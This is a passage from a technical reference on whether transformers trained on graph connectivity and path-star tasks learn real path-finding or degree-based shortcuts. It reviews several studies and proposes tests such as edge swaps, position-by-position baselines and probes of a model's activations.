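The edges form two chains, 1 → 4 → 2 → 5 and 3 → 6. No edge starts at 5 or 6, so no path leads from them to any other node. No edge ends at 1 or 3, so no path leads to them. A simple rule is therefore to answer "not connected" if the first node in the query has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise.

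There are 30 ordered pairs of different nodes, and a path joins seven of them. The rule gets all seven right, along with 16 of the other 23. It errs only by calling unconnected pairs connected, such as 1 and 6, which have the necessary edges but lie on different chains. On a test with equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, the rule would score about 85% without following any paths.

In an undirected graph, only a degree of zero rules out a connection, but nodes with higher degrees are more likely to be connected. Suppose each possible edge in a 20-node graph exists with a probability of 8%, which gives a node about 1.5 edges on average. In large random graphs with this average, about 60% of the nodes belong to one big component, a group in which every node can be reached from every other. A node is outside it only if all its neighbours are, so the chance of being inside is about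 60% for a node with one edge, 84% for a node with two and 93% for a node with three. Two nodes with three edges each are both in the big component about 87% of the time, compared with 35% for two nodes with one edge each. These figures are only approximate for a 20-node graph.

### A model that looked for missing edges

In 2024, Abbe and colleagues found that a trained model used the rule for directed edges. They cited this result to justify their ring graphs, in which degree gives no clue. The model was a decoder-only transformer with about 10 million weights, trained on graphs with 24 nodes and 24 randomly placed edges. Half of the queries named unconnected nodes, and the rest were split equally among nodes one, two, three and four edges apart.

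After about 2,000 training steps, the model scored more than 80% on new graphs according to the main text, or roughly 80% according to the appendix. It classified all the connected pairs correctly but only about 60% of the unconnected ones. Its perfect accuracy on pairs up to four edges apart does not show that it finds paths, because a model that answers "connected" by default would achieve the same accuracy.

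Abbe and colleagues calculated that the rule based on missing edges would score about 82% on the same data. Since the rule is always right on connected pairs, it must classify about 64% of the unconnected ones correctly. It does so well because of the number of edges. With 24 edges on 24 nodes, about 35% of nodes have no outgoing edge and about 35% have no incoming edge, so the rule labels about 58% of all pairs "not connected", and a larger share of the unconnected ones.

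The model's answers closely matched the rule's. In almost every case where the model answered "not connected", the first node had no outgoing edge or the second had no incoming edge. However, the model sometimes answered "connected" even when one of these edges was missing. On graphs made of separate rings, where every node has one edge in and one out, the model always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even when following two edges would have been enough to find the answer.

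Removing the clue was not enough for a model to learn path-finding. The same small transformer failed on rings of seven nodes when it trained on that size alone. When Abbe and colleagues trained it on a mix of rings of two to seven nodes, it learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to make progress on seven within the first 30,000 steps. In the path-star experiments too, removing a shortcut was not enough, but shorter versions of the task helped.

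### Near-perfect on random graphs, near zero on two chains

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied undirected graphs. Their model predicts which nodes are connected for all pairs at once, so a graph counts as correct only if every prediction is right. This is a much stricter test than asking about a single pair.

A standard two-layer transformer was trained on one billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 8%. Each graph appeared only once, and there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size. The model was almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or cliques (groups in which every node is adjacent to every other). An extensive search over training settings didn't help, and neither did adding layers.

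This model can't have relied on degree alone. A node with one edge can belong to the big component or to an isolated pair, and a rule based only on degree can't distinguish the two cases, so it would misclassify at least one pair of nodes in many graphs. Ye and colleagues argue that such models learn a mixture of a real path-finding procedure and a degree rule. To explain how the mixture arises, they first work out the longest path the procedure can handle.

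### Why each layer triples the reach

Their analysis uses a simplified architecture, the disentangled transformer. Each attention layer appends its result to the information already stored for a node, whereas a standard transformer adds the two together. There are no feed-forward layers, and the attention scores don't pass through a softmax. For a graph with n nodes, the model computes

h₀ = [I, A]

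h_ℓ = [h_{ℓ−1}, (1/n) · ReLU(h_{ℓ−1} W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}ᵀ) · h_{ℓ−1}]

A is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, I is the identity matrix, W_ℓ holds the learned weights of layer ℓ, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The model adds up the n-by-n blocks of the last h, and a positive entry in the sum means it predicts that the two nodes are connected.

The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ counts the ways to get from i to j in k steps, where a step may also stay in place. It is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k edges apart, so a high enough power of A shows which pairs of nodes are connected.

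If every W_ℓ is the identity matrix, a layer multiplies three copies of its input. A block containing Aᵐ then produces A³ᵐ, so the highest power goes from A to A³ after one layer and A⁹ after two.

For example, in a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 10 in order, node 1 starts with information about nodes 1 and 2, and node 3 starts with information about nodes 2, 3 and 4. They have node 2 in common, so the first layer gives them a positive attention score. Node 1 then copies node 3's information, which includes node 4, three edges away. After this layer, node 1 has information about nodes 1 to 4, and node 7 has information about nodes 4 to 10. They have node 4 in common, so in the second layer node 1 can copy from node 7 and get information about node 10, nine edges away.

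An L-layer model of this kind can therefore solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes in the same component. The limit is 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three. The longest path in the two-chain test has nine edges, so a two-layer model of this kind could have solved it.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights can do better. The proof distinguishes two cases:

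- **Some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in some graph.** Non-negative weights can't cancel this error later. One can keep the few edges that cause it and add a separate chain of length 3ᴸ + 1, which produces a graph of that diameter on which the model gives a false "yes".
- **No layer ever makes this error.** Information can then only pass between nodes whose stored information overlaps, so each layer at most triples the distance. The model misses any pair 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart.

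The proof guarantees that both parts of the construction fit in graphs with at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2 nodes. For two layers (L = 2), that is 23 nodes, slightly more than in the experiment with chains and cliques.

The limit also appeared in training, although the weights could become negative. Simplified two-layer models trained on 24-node graphs reached 99% accuracy on pairs up to 9 edges apart, but not on more distant ones. For simplified three-layer models trained on 64-node graphs, the cutoff was 27 edges. A standard two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond 9 edges. This supports applying the limit to standard models, but the proof covers only the simplified one.

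### Splitting the weights into two parts

Renumbering the nodes of a graph should renumber the answers and change nothing else. If every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are non-negative, each n-by-n block of a weight matrix can contain only two different values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else. The whole matrix then has the form

W_ℓ = A_ℓ ⊗ I + B_ℓ ⊗ J

where J is a table filled with ones, and A_ℓ and B_ℓ are small matrices that say how strongly each block uses I and J. (A_ℓ is unrelated to the adjacency table A.)

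The part with I compares the stored information of two nodes entry by entry, so it gives a positive score only if they have a node in common. This is the path-finding procedure described above, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel. The part with J multiplies the sum of one node's entries by the sum of the other's. In the first layer, each sum for the adjacency table is the node's degree plus one, so the score depends only on the degrees. Ye and colleagues call this part the heuristic channel.

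The following scores come from comparing rows of the adjacency table in the first layer, before any learned weights scale them.

| Two nodes | Part with I | Part with J |
|---|---|---|
| In the same ten-node clique | 10 | 100 |
| In different ten-node cliques | 0 | 100 |
| Adjacent, inside a ten-node chain | 2 | 9 |
| Inside different ten-node chains | 0 | 9 |
| Isolated | 0 | 1 |

The part with J gives the same score whether the two nodes are in the same clique or in different ones. In random graphs, where high-degree nodes tend to be connected, its scores help predict whether two nodes are connected. On the two test graphs, a model that gives this part enough weight will predict connections between nodes that have no path between them.

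Ye and colleagues checked whether ordinary training leads to weights of this form. A one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, starting from random weights with no constraints, came close, as did models with two and three layers. The split therefore describes their simplified models reasonably well, even though training did not enforce everything the theorem assumes.

### How long paths strengthen the degree rule

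Training adjusts both parts of the weights to reduce the loss. For the degree-based part, what matters is how the loss changes when that part becomes slightly stronger. Up to a positive constant, the change is the average over training graphs of

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs)

D is the resulting increase in the model's score for a pair, and φ is the model's current probability that the pair is connected. If the result is negative, strengthening the degree rule lowers the loss, so training strengthens it.

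The factor (1 − φ)/φ gives connected pairs a large weight when the model assigns them a low probability φ. It is 9 when φ is 0.1, 1 when φ is 0.5, and about 0.01 when φ is 0.99. Early in training, the model gives most connected pairs a low probability, so both parts grow. In the one-layer experiment, this phase lasted for about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the model is confident about the connected pairs within its reach, those pairs have little effect, and the false connections created by the degree rule shrink the degree part.

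For a pair beyond the 3ᴸ limit, however, the path-finding part always gives a score of zero. Without the degree rule, φ stays close to zero and the factor stays large. Because only the degree rule can reduce the loss on such a pair, long paths continue to strengthen that rule.

Ye and colleagues use this to derive how individual graphs affect the degree rule, starting from a model with no degree-based part. A connected graph whose diameter exceeds the limit strengthens the rule. A disconnected graph within the limit weakens it if the false connections outweigh the remaining gain on connected pairs.

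A disconnected graph that contains a long path has effects that both strengthen and weaken the degree rule, and the theorem about connected graphs doesn't determine which effect is larger. This matters for the experiment with standard transformers because most of the long paths in its training data must have come from disconnected graphs. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 8%, a graph has about four isolated nodes on average, so very few of the training graphs are connected. Under the formula, the disconnected graphs with long paths could have strengthened the degree rule, but the theorem doesn't show that they did.

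### What the proof assumes

The training result applies to the simplified transformer under several conditions:

- The training data are random graphs, some of which are disconnected.
- The weights are non-negative and have the two-part form in every layer from the start.
- The model turns a score z into a probability by φ = 1 − e^(−αz), with α > 0, and trains on the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Training follows the average gradient over all possible graphs in small steps, with a small penalty on large weights, and sets any weight that would become negative to zero.
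- At the end of training, the false connections outweigh the gains on connected pairs.

If the last condition holds, the degree-based part must vanish. But the condition describes the outcome of training, so we can't use it to work out in advance how many long paths a dataset can contain. According to the paper's summary, the result depends on whether most training graphs are within the limit. The formula doesn't put the tipping point at half, though, because it weights connected pairs according to how well the model already predicts them.

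The proof also does not show that a model learns the task once the shortcut is removed. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model without the degree-based part reaches its full range of 3ᴸ, but the lemma they cite shows only that such a model never predicts a connection between nodes farther apart than that. The lemma does not rule out the model missing some connected pairs within the range.

### Training only on graphs within reach

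If long paths cause the problem, leaving them out of the training data should help. The first test trained the one-layer model, which has a limit of 3, on 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes. Ye and colleagues calculated the path-finding and degree-based parts' shares of the sum of the squared weights. With unrestricted data, the path-finding share rose during training, while the degree-based share rose at first and then fell without disappearing. When the training data included only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the path-finding share rose to nearly 100%, and the degree-based part never grew.

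The choice of cut-off mattered in both directions. The test graphs contained two chains of length 2 or 3, apparently counted in edges:

- With training graphs of diameter up to 2, models could solve chains of length 2 but not of length 3.
- With a cut-off of 3, they did well on both lengths, for edge probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.32.
- With a cut-off of 4, they had trouble with both and came to rely on the degree rule.

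The failure with a cut-off of 2 shows why the gap in the proof matters. Those training graphs contained no path beyond the model's limit, but the model still didn't learn to use its full range because it also needed examples at the limit.

A few graphs with paths beyond the limit did no harm. When the researchers varied the share of such graphs, the model still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the path-finding part made up more than roughly 90% of the squared weights. Filtering therefore doesn't have to be exact, which is useful because the limit has been proved only for the simplified architecture.

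The more important test repeated the original experiment with the standard two-layer transformer, but trained it only on 20-node graphs of diameter 9 or less. This model learned to solve the two ten-node chains, on which the model trained without the diameter limit had scored close to zero, and it also did better on the two cliques. The same architecture could therefore learn a procedure that worked on graphs very unlike its training data. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues likewise found that small transformers can learn to search a graph if the training distribution is right.

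The filtered model generalised to new shapes, but not to longer paths. The longest path in the two-chain test has nine edges, which is both the limit for a two-layer model and the largest diameter allowed in training. Handling longer paths would require a deeper model and training graphs suited to it.

Deeper models pose a problem for this explanation. A three-layer model has a limit of 27, and no path in a 20-node graph can have more than 19 edges, so every training graph is within that limit. Long paths therefore can't be strengthening the degree rule. Yet Ye and colleagues report that models with more layers also failed on the chains and cliques when the training data were unrestricted.

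Their results with a cut-off of 2 offer a partial answer, since those models also lacked examples at their limit. But those models could still solve chains of the same length as the paths they had trained on. A deeper model trained on 20-node graphs should therefore solve chains of nine edges, unless paths that long were too rare in training. The experiments show that filtering works for the two-layer model, but long paths are probably not the only reason standard transformers learn the wrong rule.

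### Why the result does not carry over directly to path reconstruction

In a path-star graph, a model can't use degree in place of path-finding in the same way, because every leading node has two edges and every target node has one. In the example with the arms 7 4 9 2, 7 1 8 5 and 7 6 3 10, the part with J would give all nine pairs of a leading node and a target node the same score, (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6, even though only three of those pairs are on the same arm.

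No degree rule predicts the pairing, so leaving out long paths can't improve path reconstruction by suppressing one. It might still help by giving the model tasks that it can already partly solve. This is consistent with the fine-tuned language models that did better on long arms after training on shorter ones.

The connectivity procedure also does not pair the ends of a path-star graph. Without edge directions, all nodes in the graph are connected, so a model that computes high powers of A correctly outputs "yes" for every pair. To pair the ends, the model would have to use edge direction or distance. In the example, nodes 1 and 5 are two edges apart, while 1 and 2 are four edges apart through node 7. Ye and colleagues did not train models to make that distinction.

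The 3ᴸ limit also doesn't explain why models fail on short arms. The leading node and target node of a five-node arm are three edges apart, which is within the limit for a single simplified layer. The same formula would give Frydenlund's eight-layer models a limit of 6,561. But those models received a shuffled list of edges and had a causal mask, whereas the connectivity models received a table in which each node's neighbours were already collected in one row. The limit can't be applied to an edge list without accounting for the computation needed to collect each node's neighbours.

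The training signal also differs. In a 20-node connectivity example, the model must answer for 190 pairs, many of them only one or two edges apart. A model that can connect nodes two edges apart gets more pairs right than one that can connect only neighbours, so each step towards the full procedure lowers the loss. Frydenlund would call this subtask decomposition, which the task of pairing path ends lacks. Ye and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs the model had to answer for, so their experiments can't show how much of its success depended on these shorter subtasks.

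## Tests on a model's outputs

The connectivity models of Ye and colleagues were almost perfect on new random graphs and still failed on two chains, so a high score can't identify the rule behind it. A more informative test starts from a rule that the model might be using:

1. Write both the intended algorithm and the suspected shortcut as programs.
2. Run the shortcut on the test data and record its accuracy at every output position.
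3. Compare the model with it, position by position and then answer by answer.
4. Build inputs on which the two programs give different answers, and check which program the model matches.

### A baseline that uses only the shortcut

For the path-star task, the shortcut takes a few lines of Python:

```
def shortcut(edges, start, target, M):
    node = random.choice([v for u, v in edges if u == start])
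    answer = [start, node]
    while len(answer) < M:
        node = next(v for u, v in edges if u == node)
        answer.append(node)
    return answer
```

The program receives the target but never uses it. A variant copies the target from the query into the last position. The table gives the expected accuracy of both programs on graphs with three arms of four nodes, such as the example, whose answer is 7 1 8 5.

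| Program | Test | Start | Leading node | Middle node | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and follow edges | Teacher forcing | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Guess and follow edges | Free generation | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Guess, follow edges, copy target | Teacher forcing | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Guess, follow edges, copy target | Free generation | 100% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Trace backward from the target | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

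The two shortcuts differ only in free generation. Accuracy by position can also rule out one program without confirming any other. A model that always picked the start node's lowest-numbered or first-listed neighbour would get the leading node right 33% of the time too.

### Free generation and teacher forcing

Teacher forcing and free generation must give the same share of completely correct answers if the model always writes its most probable token. Until its first mistake, the model receives the same tokens in both tests, so it makes that mistake at the same position. Comparing the two shares is therefore a useful check on the evaluation code. In one row of Frydenlund's 2025 results, three of five runs clearly beat chance on whole answers under teacher forcing, but all five did in free generation. Unless the two tests used different graphs, one of these figures is probably wrong.

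Free generation and teacher forcing can give different results when researchers score part of the output separately. With the lists of path ends, for example, all 80 models could answer from a correct scratchpad, but only four could reliably write one. Free generation shows whether a model can do the whole task by itself, while teacher forcing helps locate the step that fails.

Free generation should not search over possible answers. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one. Suppose a model guesses the leading node but gives a low probability to any arm that ends at the wrong target. With enough beams, the search would cover every arm and return the right one, even though the model had only guessed the leading node. Frydenlund used a single beam and checked that this was equivalent to always taking the most probable token.

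### Comparing individual answers

Two programs can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Suppose that a rule for a yes/no task is right on 82% of questions and a model on 80%, roughly the figures in Abbe and colleagues' connectivity experiment. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two would agree on

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 69%

of the questions. Depending on how the mistakes overlap, agreement could be anywhere from 62% to 98%. A value near the top of that range is evidence that the model uses the rule or something close to it. The questions that the rule gets wrong are the most useful, because on all the others the intended algorithm gives the same answer as the rule.

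When a shortcut involves guessing, the model's probabilities are more informative than agreement on single answers. On the example graph, a model that guesses should give 4, 1 and 6 a probability of about a third each, whatever the target. If the probabilities shift when only the target changes, the model is using the target somehow, though it may not be tracing the arm correctly.

### Exchanging two edges

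The following test is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published experiment. It replaces the edges 4–9 and 1–8 of the example graph with 4–8 and 1–9:

```
before            after
7 - 4 - 9 - 2     7 - 4 - 8 - 5
7 - 1 - 8 - 5     7 - 1 - 9 - 2
7 - 6 - 3 - 10    7 - 6 - 3 - 10
```

In the edge list, this edge swap only makes the 9 in 4 9 and the 8 in 1 8 trade places:

```
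before: 6 3,  8 5,  7 4,  9 2,  7 1,  3 10,  4 9,  1 8,  7 6
after:  6 3,  8 5,  7 4,  9 2,  7 1,  3 10,  4 8,  1 9,  7 6
```

Each node has the same degree as before, and the start node's neighbours are still 4, 1 and 6, but the answer for target 5 changes from 7 1 8 5 to 7 4 8 5. A program that relies only on degree, adjacency to the start or numerical order picks the same node after 7 in both graphs, so it can be right on at most one.

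Only the leading node should count towards the score, since a model can find the rest by edge lookup. Under teacher forcing, a model that answered 1 both times would get seven of the eight tokens right across the two graphs, even though the swap had no effect on its choice. Counting a pair of graphs as correct only if the model gets both leading nodes right also helps. A model that traces the arm then scores 100%, a model that guesses independently on each graph scores 1/9, and a model whose choice never changes scores zero.

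The swapped graph is an ordinary path-star graph, just as likely to appear in training as the original, so a wrong answer can't be due to an unfamiliar kind of input. As a control, the answer for target 10 should stay the same, because the swap doesn't change its arm. A second control is to reshuffle the edges of either graph, which should also leave the answers the same. A change would expose a rule based on positions in the list.

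The edges have to come from the same depth in their arms. Exchanging the ends of 4–9 and 8–5 would also preserve every degree, but it would produce the arms 7 4 5 and 7 1 8 9 2. Their lengths differ, so a model trained on arms of equal length could fail for that reason alone.

An arm with M nodes has M − 2 depths at which a swap changes the pairing. In the example, the other possible swap exchanges the ends of 9–2 and 8–5, which changes the answer for target 5 to 7 4 9 5. A model that traces whole arms should respond to a swap at any depth. If a model responds only at some depths, its rule uses only part of the arm.

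### Connected and unconnected pairs with the same degrees

The same swap can remove the clue that degree gives in yes/no questions. In the example without node 7, a path joins nodes 1 and 5 before the swap but not after it, yet the two nodes have degree one in both graphs. Any rule based only on their degrees therefore gives the same answer for both graphs and scores exactly 50%.

In a random graph, a swap separates the two nodes if one of the swapped edges lies on every path between them and the other is in a different component that would split without it. If the second component stayed connected, the new edges would reconnect the two nodes through it.

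A model that always answers "connected" also scores 50% on such pairs, as Abbe and colleagues' model did on rings, so it's worth reporting accuracy on connected and unconnected pairs separately. A perfect score on both rules out only the shortcuts for which the pairs are matched. In a random graph, the swap can change the degrees of a node's neighbours, the size of its component and the number of nodes two edges away, and a model could be using any of these instead of following a path.

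### Changing the size or shape of the graph

A model that succeeds on much larger graphs, or on a shape absent from training, has probably learned something general. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that follows a valid procedure can still have too few layers for longer arms or encounter input positions it never learned to handle. Semformer's accuracy, for instance, dropped from nearly 100% on graphs with 20 arms to 2.8% on graphs with 25, but this doesn't show whether it was tracing arms on the smaller graphs.

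Testing on graphs of different shapes can help separate shortcuts from other causes of failure. Frydenlund describes a test by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which large language models failed a connectivity task much more often on chains and cliques than on other graphs. Frydenlund takes this as a sign that the models were using a shortcut or applying their algorithm inconsistently. Failures on cliques are better evidence of a shortcut than failures on chains. A model might fail on a chain because it can't follow that many edges, but path length can't explain failures on a clique, where all nodes are adjacent. However, a clique also has far more edges than a typical random graph, which may itself cause errors.

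### A map rebuilt from taxi directions

A researcher who doesn't know which shortcut to suspect can test whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map is a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a series of compass directions such as "east" or "north". Unlike in the path-star task, the prompt doesn't list the edges, so a model has to learn the map from the routes.

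They generated the routes in three ways and trained separate models on each:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real rides.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that are shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that wander through the streets.

The test data contained only origin-destination pairs absent from the training data, and 96% to 99% of the routes generated for them were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and nearly 100% of its next turns were legal.

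Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but if the board has 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. A model whose next-token predictions were always exactly right would have recovered the rules in full, but one whose predictions are almost always right may still be far from recovering them.

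The metrics therefore compare longer continuations. In the taxi task, the state is the current intersection and the destination. Two routes should allow exactly the same continuations if, and only if, they lead to the same state. The metrics use the shortest continuations that distinguish two routes. Every turn in such a continuation is possible after one route, and every turn except the last is possible after the other. A continuation counts as possible for the model if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

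- **Compression precision** uses routes to the same state. No continuation should separate them, so a pair of routes scores 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise.
- **Distinction precision** uses routes to different states. It is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the two states.
- **Distinction recall** is the share of the true separating continuations that the model recognises as such.

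| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even the model trained on random walks treated two routes to the same state as different about half the time. The compression metric is strict, since one turn just above the 1% threshold is enough to make a pair fail, but Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and ways of deciding which turns the model accepts.

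To make the inconsistency visible, they rebuilt a map from routes that the random-walk model generated for 6,400 random origin-destination pairs. Their algorithm starts from the true intersections and adds a false street only when a generated route can't be drawn without it. It also limits how many streets meet at an intersection and how long a street can be. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that pointed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

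A few random errors could also produce false streets. As a control, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate and rebuilt the map from those routes. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors must follow a pattern. The map rebuilt from the model's routes still depends on the algorithm's rules, so it is better evidence that no single realistic map fits those routes than of what the model has stored.

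In another test, they forced the models off their routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
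| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training sequences averaged about 41 tokens. On a route of that length, a 1% chance of a detour per turn produces at least one detour about a third of the time. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points at that rate, so most of the routes with any detour must have failed. Replacing the model's turn with its lowest-ranked legal turn gave similar results, except that the random-walk model's share of valid routes dropped to 51% at the highest detour rate.

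Vafa and colleagues conclude that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. The difference between the models supports this, but the shortest-path training data also contains no examples of a driver leaving the best route, and that alone could explain much of the fragility. The random-walk model is a partial counterexample, because it handled a detour at half of all turns even though its map was incoherent and its compression precision was only 0.50.

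They found a similar split in models trained on the board game Othello. A model trained on tournament games did badly on the compression and distinction tests and failed as soon as it was forced into other moves. A model trained on synthetic games did well on all three tests, although checking whether next moves were legal and probing the internal state had shown little difference between the two models.

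They also gave language models from 2024 and earlier seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined the seating. When two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, GPT-4's compression precision was only 0.21. According to the text, no model exceeded 0.40 on this metric, but the results table gives 0.53 for the largest Qwen 1.5 model. These results don't cover current systems, but they show that a model can give correct final answers while making inconsistent judgements along the way.

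These metrics need a task with known states and rules, and they don't identify the rule that a model follows instead of the task's own. The ideas of compression and distinction also apply to path-star graphs, where the suspected rules are known. Two shuffles of one edge list describe the same graph, so a model should give the same answer to both, which corresponds to compression. An edge swap produces two nearly identical lists that need different answers, which corresponds to distinction.

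### Decoy paths and the clues they can add

Wrong alternatives can bring a shortcut of their own. If the wrong paths in a test were always shorter than the right ones, a model could choose by length. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, took several precautions against such clues. Their models had to write a path from node 1 to node 2 in an undirected graph, and their program built each graph as follows:

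1. It laid down two correct paths, with two nodes between start and goal in the short version of the task and four in the long version.
2. It added decoys that also began at node 1 and had the same length, but ended at a node other than the goal. The paths had no intermediate nodes in common.
3. It attached side branches, so that a node on a path often had more than one possible successor.
4. It randomly renumbered all nodes except the start and the goal, and shuffled the edges.

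The renumbering matters because the program creates the correct paths before the decoys. If it numbered nodes in order of creation, low numbers would mark the correct paths. Shuffling the edges removes the same clue from the order of the list.

Some clues remain. In the short version, the number of side branches at a node follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so about 37% of the nodes that could have a branch get none, and edge lookup still works at those nodes. Many side branches also consist of a single node, which a model can recognise because that node's number appears only once in the list.

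The long version has two correct paths and one decoy, and either correct path counts as a success. A shortcut-only baseline that picked one of the three paths at random, skipped the dead ends and wrote 2 at the end would be right at most 67% of the time. The model trained on next-token prediction found a correct path 60% of the time, which alone is no evidence that it can distinguish the correct paths from the decoy. The model trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 85%, well above the baseline's maximum.

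The short version gives the number of decoys per graph as one in the main text and two in the appendix, so guessing would score at most 67% or 50%, respectively. Both models did much better, scoring 92% and 88%.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the decoys to test whether a model's internal state contains information about the correct path that the model didn't write. The paths share no intermediate nodes, so overlap can't explain a difference between that path and the decoy. Adjacency to the goal could still explain it, because one lookup from node 2 reveals the last intermediate node of each correct path but no node of the decoy.

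### Failures with another cause

A model can fail at a learnable task because it had too few examples, too few attempts or the wrong settings. Frydenlund's formula, given with the task's description, yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible problems for two arms of five nodes and a pool of 100 numbers, counting each combination of a draw and a target as one problem. A fixed dataset of a few million examples covers almost none of them, and a model can fit it by memorising accidental patterns.

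This happened in Frydenlund's 2024 experiments with shuffled edges. In every failed run under the original conditions, the training and validation losses diverged, which is a sign of overfitting. Frydenlund then added training examples that repeated a graph with a different target. With three to five arms, the losses no longer diverged, but the models still failed every time, so overfitting was not the only obstacle. When Frydenlund instead shuffled whole arms and put the query last, the same change raised the success rate with four arms from 9% to 91%, so the earlier failures in that setting were largely due to the data.

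Generating new graphs throughout training avoids a fixed dataset, but a small pool of possible graphs risks repeating the same problems many times. With only nine numbers for the nine nodes, the formula gives 725,760 combinations. Only half of these are different problems, because the order in which the program draws the two arms doesn't matter. In 100 million samples, each problem would appear about 276 times, almost always with its edges in a new order. Success on graphs this small is more convincing if training excluded the test graphs in every edge order. With seven nodes per arm, there are about 6 billion different problems, and repeats become rare.

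Chance also affects the outcome of a training run. In one of Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, the randomly generated graphs were the only difference between five runs. Three runs succeeded, one did better than chance and one did not. If all n runs of an experiment fail, success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) become unlikely at the usual 5% level:

| Runs, all failed | Success rates that become unlikely |
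|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 11 | Above 24% |
| 20 | Above 14% |

Average accuracy can hide this variation. If three of five runs on two-arm graphs reach 100% and the other two stay at 50%, the average is 80%, which no run scored. Reporting only the best run hides the failures. It is clearer to give the accuracy of every run, or the number of runs that passed a threshold fixed in advance.

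Unsuitable settings can also make a model appear unable to learn. In 2024, Frydenlund found that the models needed learned position embeddings instead of fixed sinusoidal ones, and training without attention dropout. Attention dropout randomly removes some of the information that attention passes between positions, but the task depends on exact node numbers, so that information has to arrive intact.

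Researchers have to look for such settings on an easier version of the task, as Frydenlund later did with edges listed outward. A positive control also helps. In the 2024 experiments, the same kind of model, trained on the same kind of shuffled graphs, succeeded in all 11 runs at every number of arms when it only had to write the answer in reverse, so a faulty program or an unreadable input format is unlikely to have caused the failures in the normal order.

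## Tests inside the model

Tests on outputs can't distinguish two rules that give the same answers on every valid graph, such as finding target nodes by their degree or by their place in the pairs. But the rules need different information, so the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes at each position in each layer) may reveal which rule it uses. Activations can also show how much of the task a failing model completes. For the query 7 and 5, a model that has found the 8 but not the 1 still has to guess the leading node, so its answers may look the same as those of a model that has found neither.

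The table shows what four methods should find at the hard step, where the model has written 7 and has to choose among 4, 1 and 6.

| Method | What it measures | Guessing the leading node | Relying on degree | Tracing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Where each position gets information | The three edges at 7, whatever the target | Repeats of the same number | Pairs that share a node, such as 1 8 and 8 5 |
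| Linear probe | What a simple classifier can read from an activation | The leading nodes, but not which one leads to 5 | Degrees, but not the pairing | The 8, then the 1 in a later layer |
| Activation patching | Which activations change the answer | None that carry only the pairing | Only those that carry different degrees | Those that carry the link between 5 and 1 |
| Computation graph | Which steps connect the input to the output | Steps from 7's edges to the answer | Steps that count edges | An unbroken chain from 5 through 8 to 1 |

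### Attention maps and linear probes

Attention maps are easy to obtain but can be misread, because a weight shows where a head gets information but not what it copies or whether later layers use it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found layers in which a position attended strongly to every token except one, and the low weight on that token carried the information. A mismatch between the map and the graph is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Information Flow in Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* combines attention across heads and layers, and finds that the resulting networks tend not to resemble the input graph when every node can attend to every other. Such a model may make little use of the edges, or may use them in a form the map doesn't show.

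A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a trained model's activations to predict some property of the input. In the example, one probe could predict the middle node of the queried arm, and another could predict its leading node. A probe for degree is less useful for spotting a shortcut, because it would also succeed on a model that counts edges as part of a correct solution.

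Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note in their review of criticisms of probing that a probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe can learn. A powerful probe might compute the arm from the edges stored in the activations, even if the model never did. Training the same probe on a network with random weights is a useful control, because that network's activations also contain the edge list in scrambled form.

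### Exchanging activations across an edge swap

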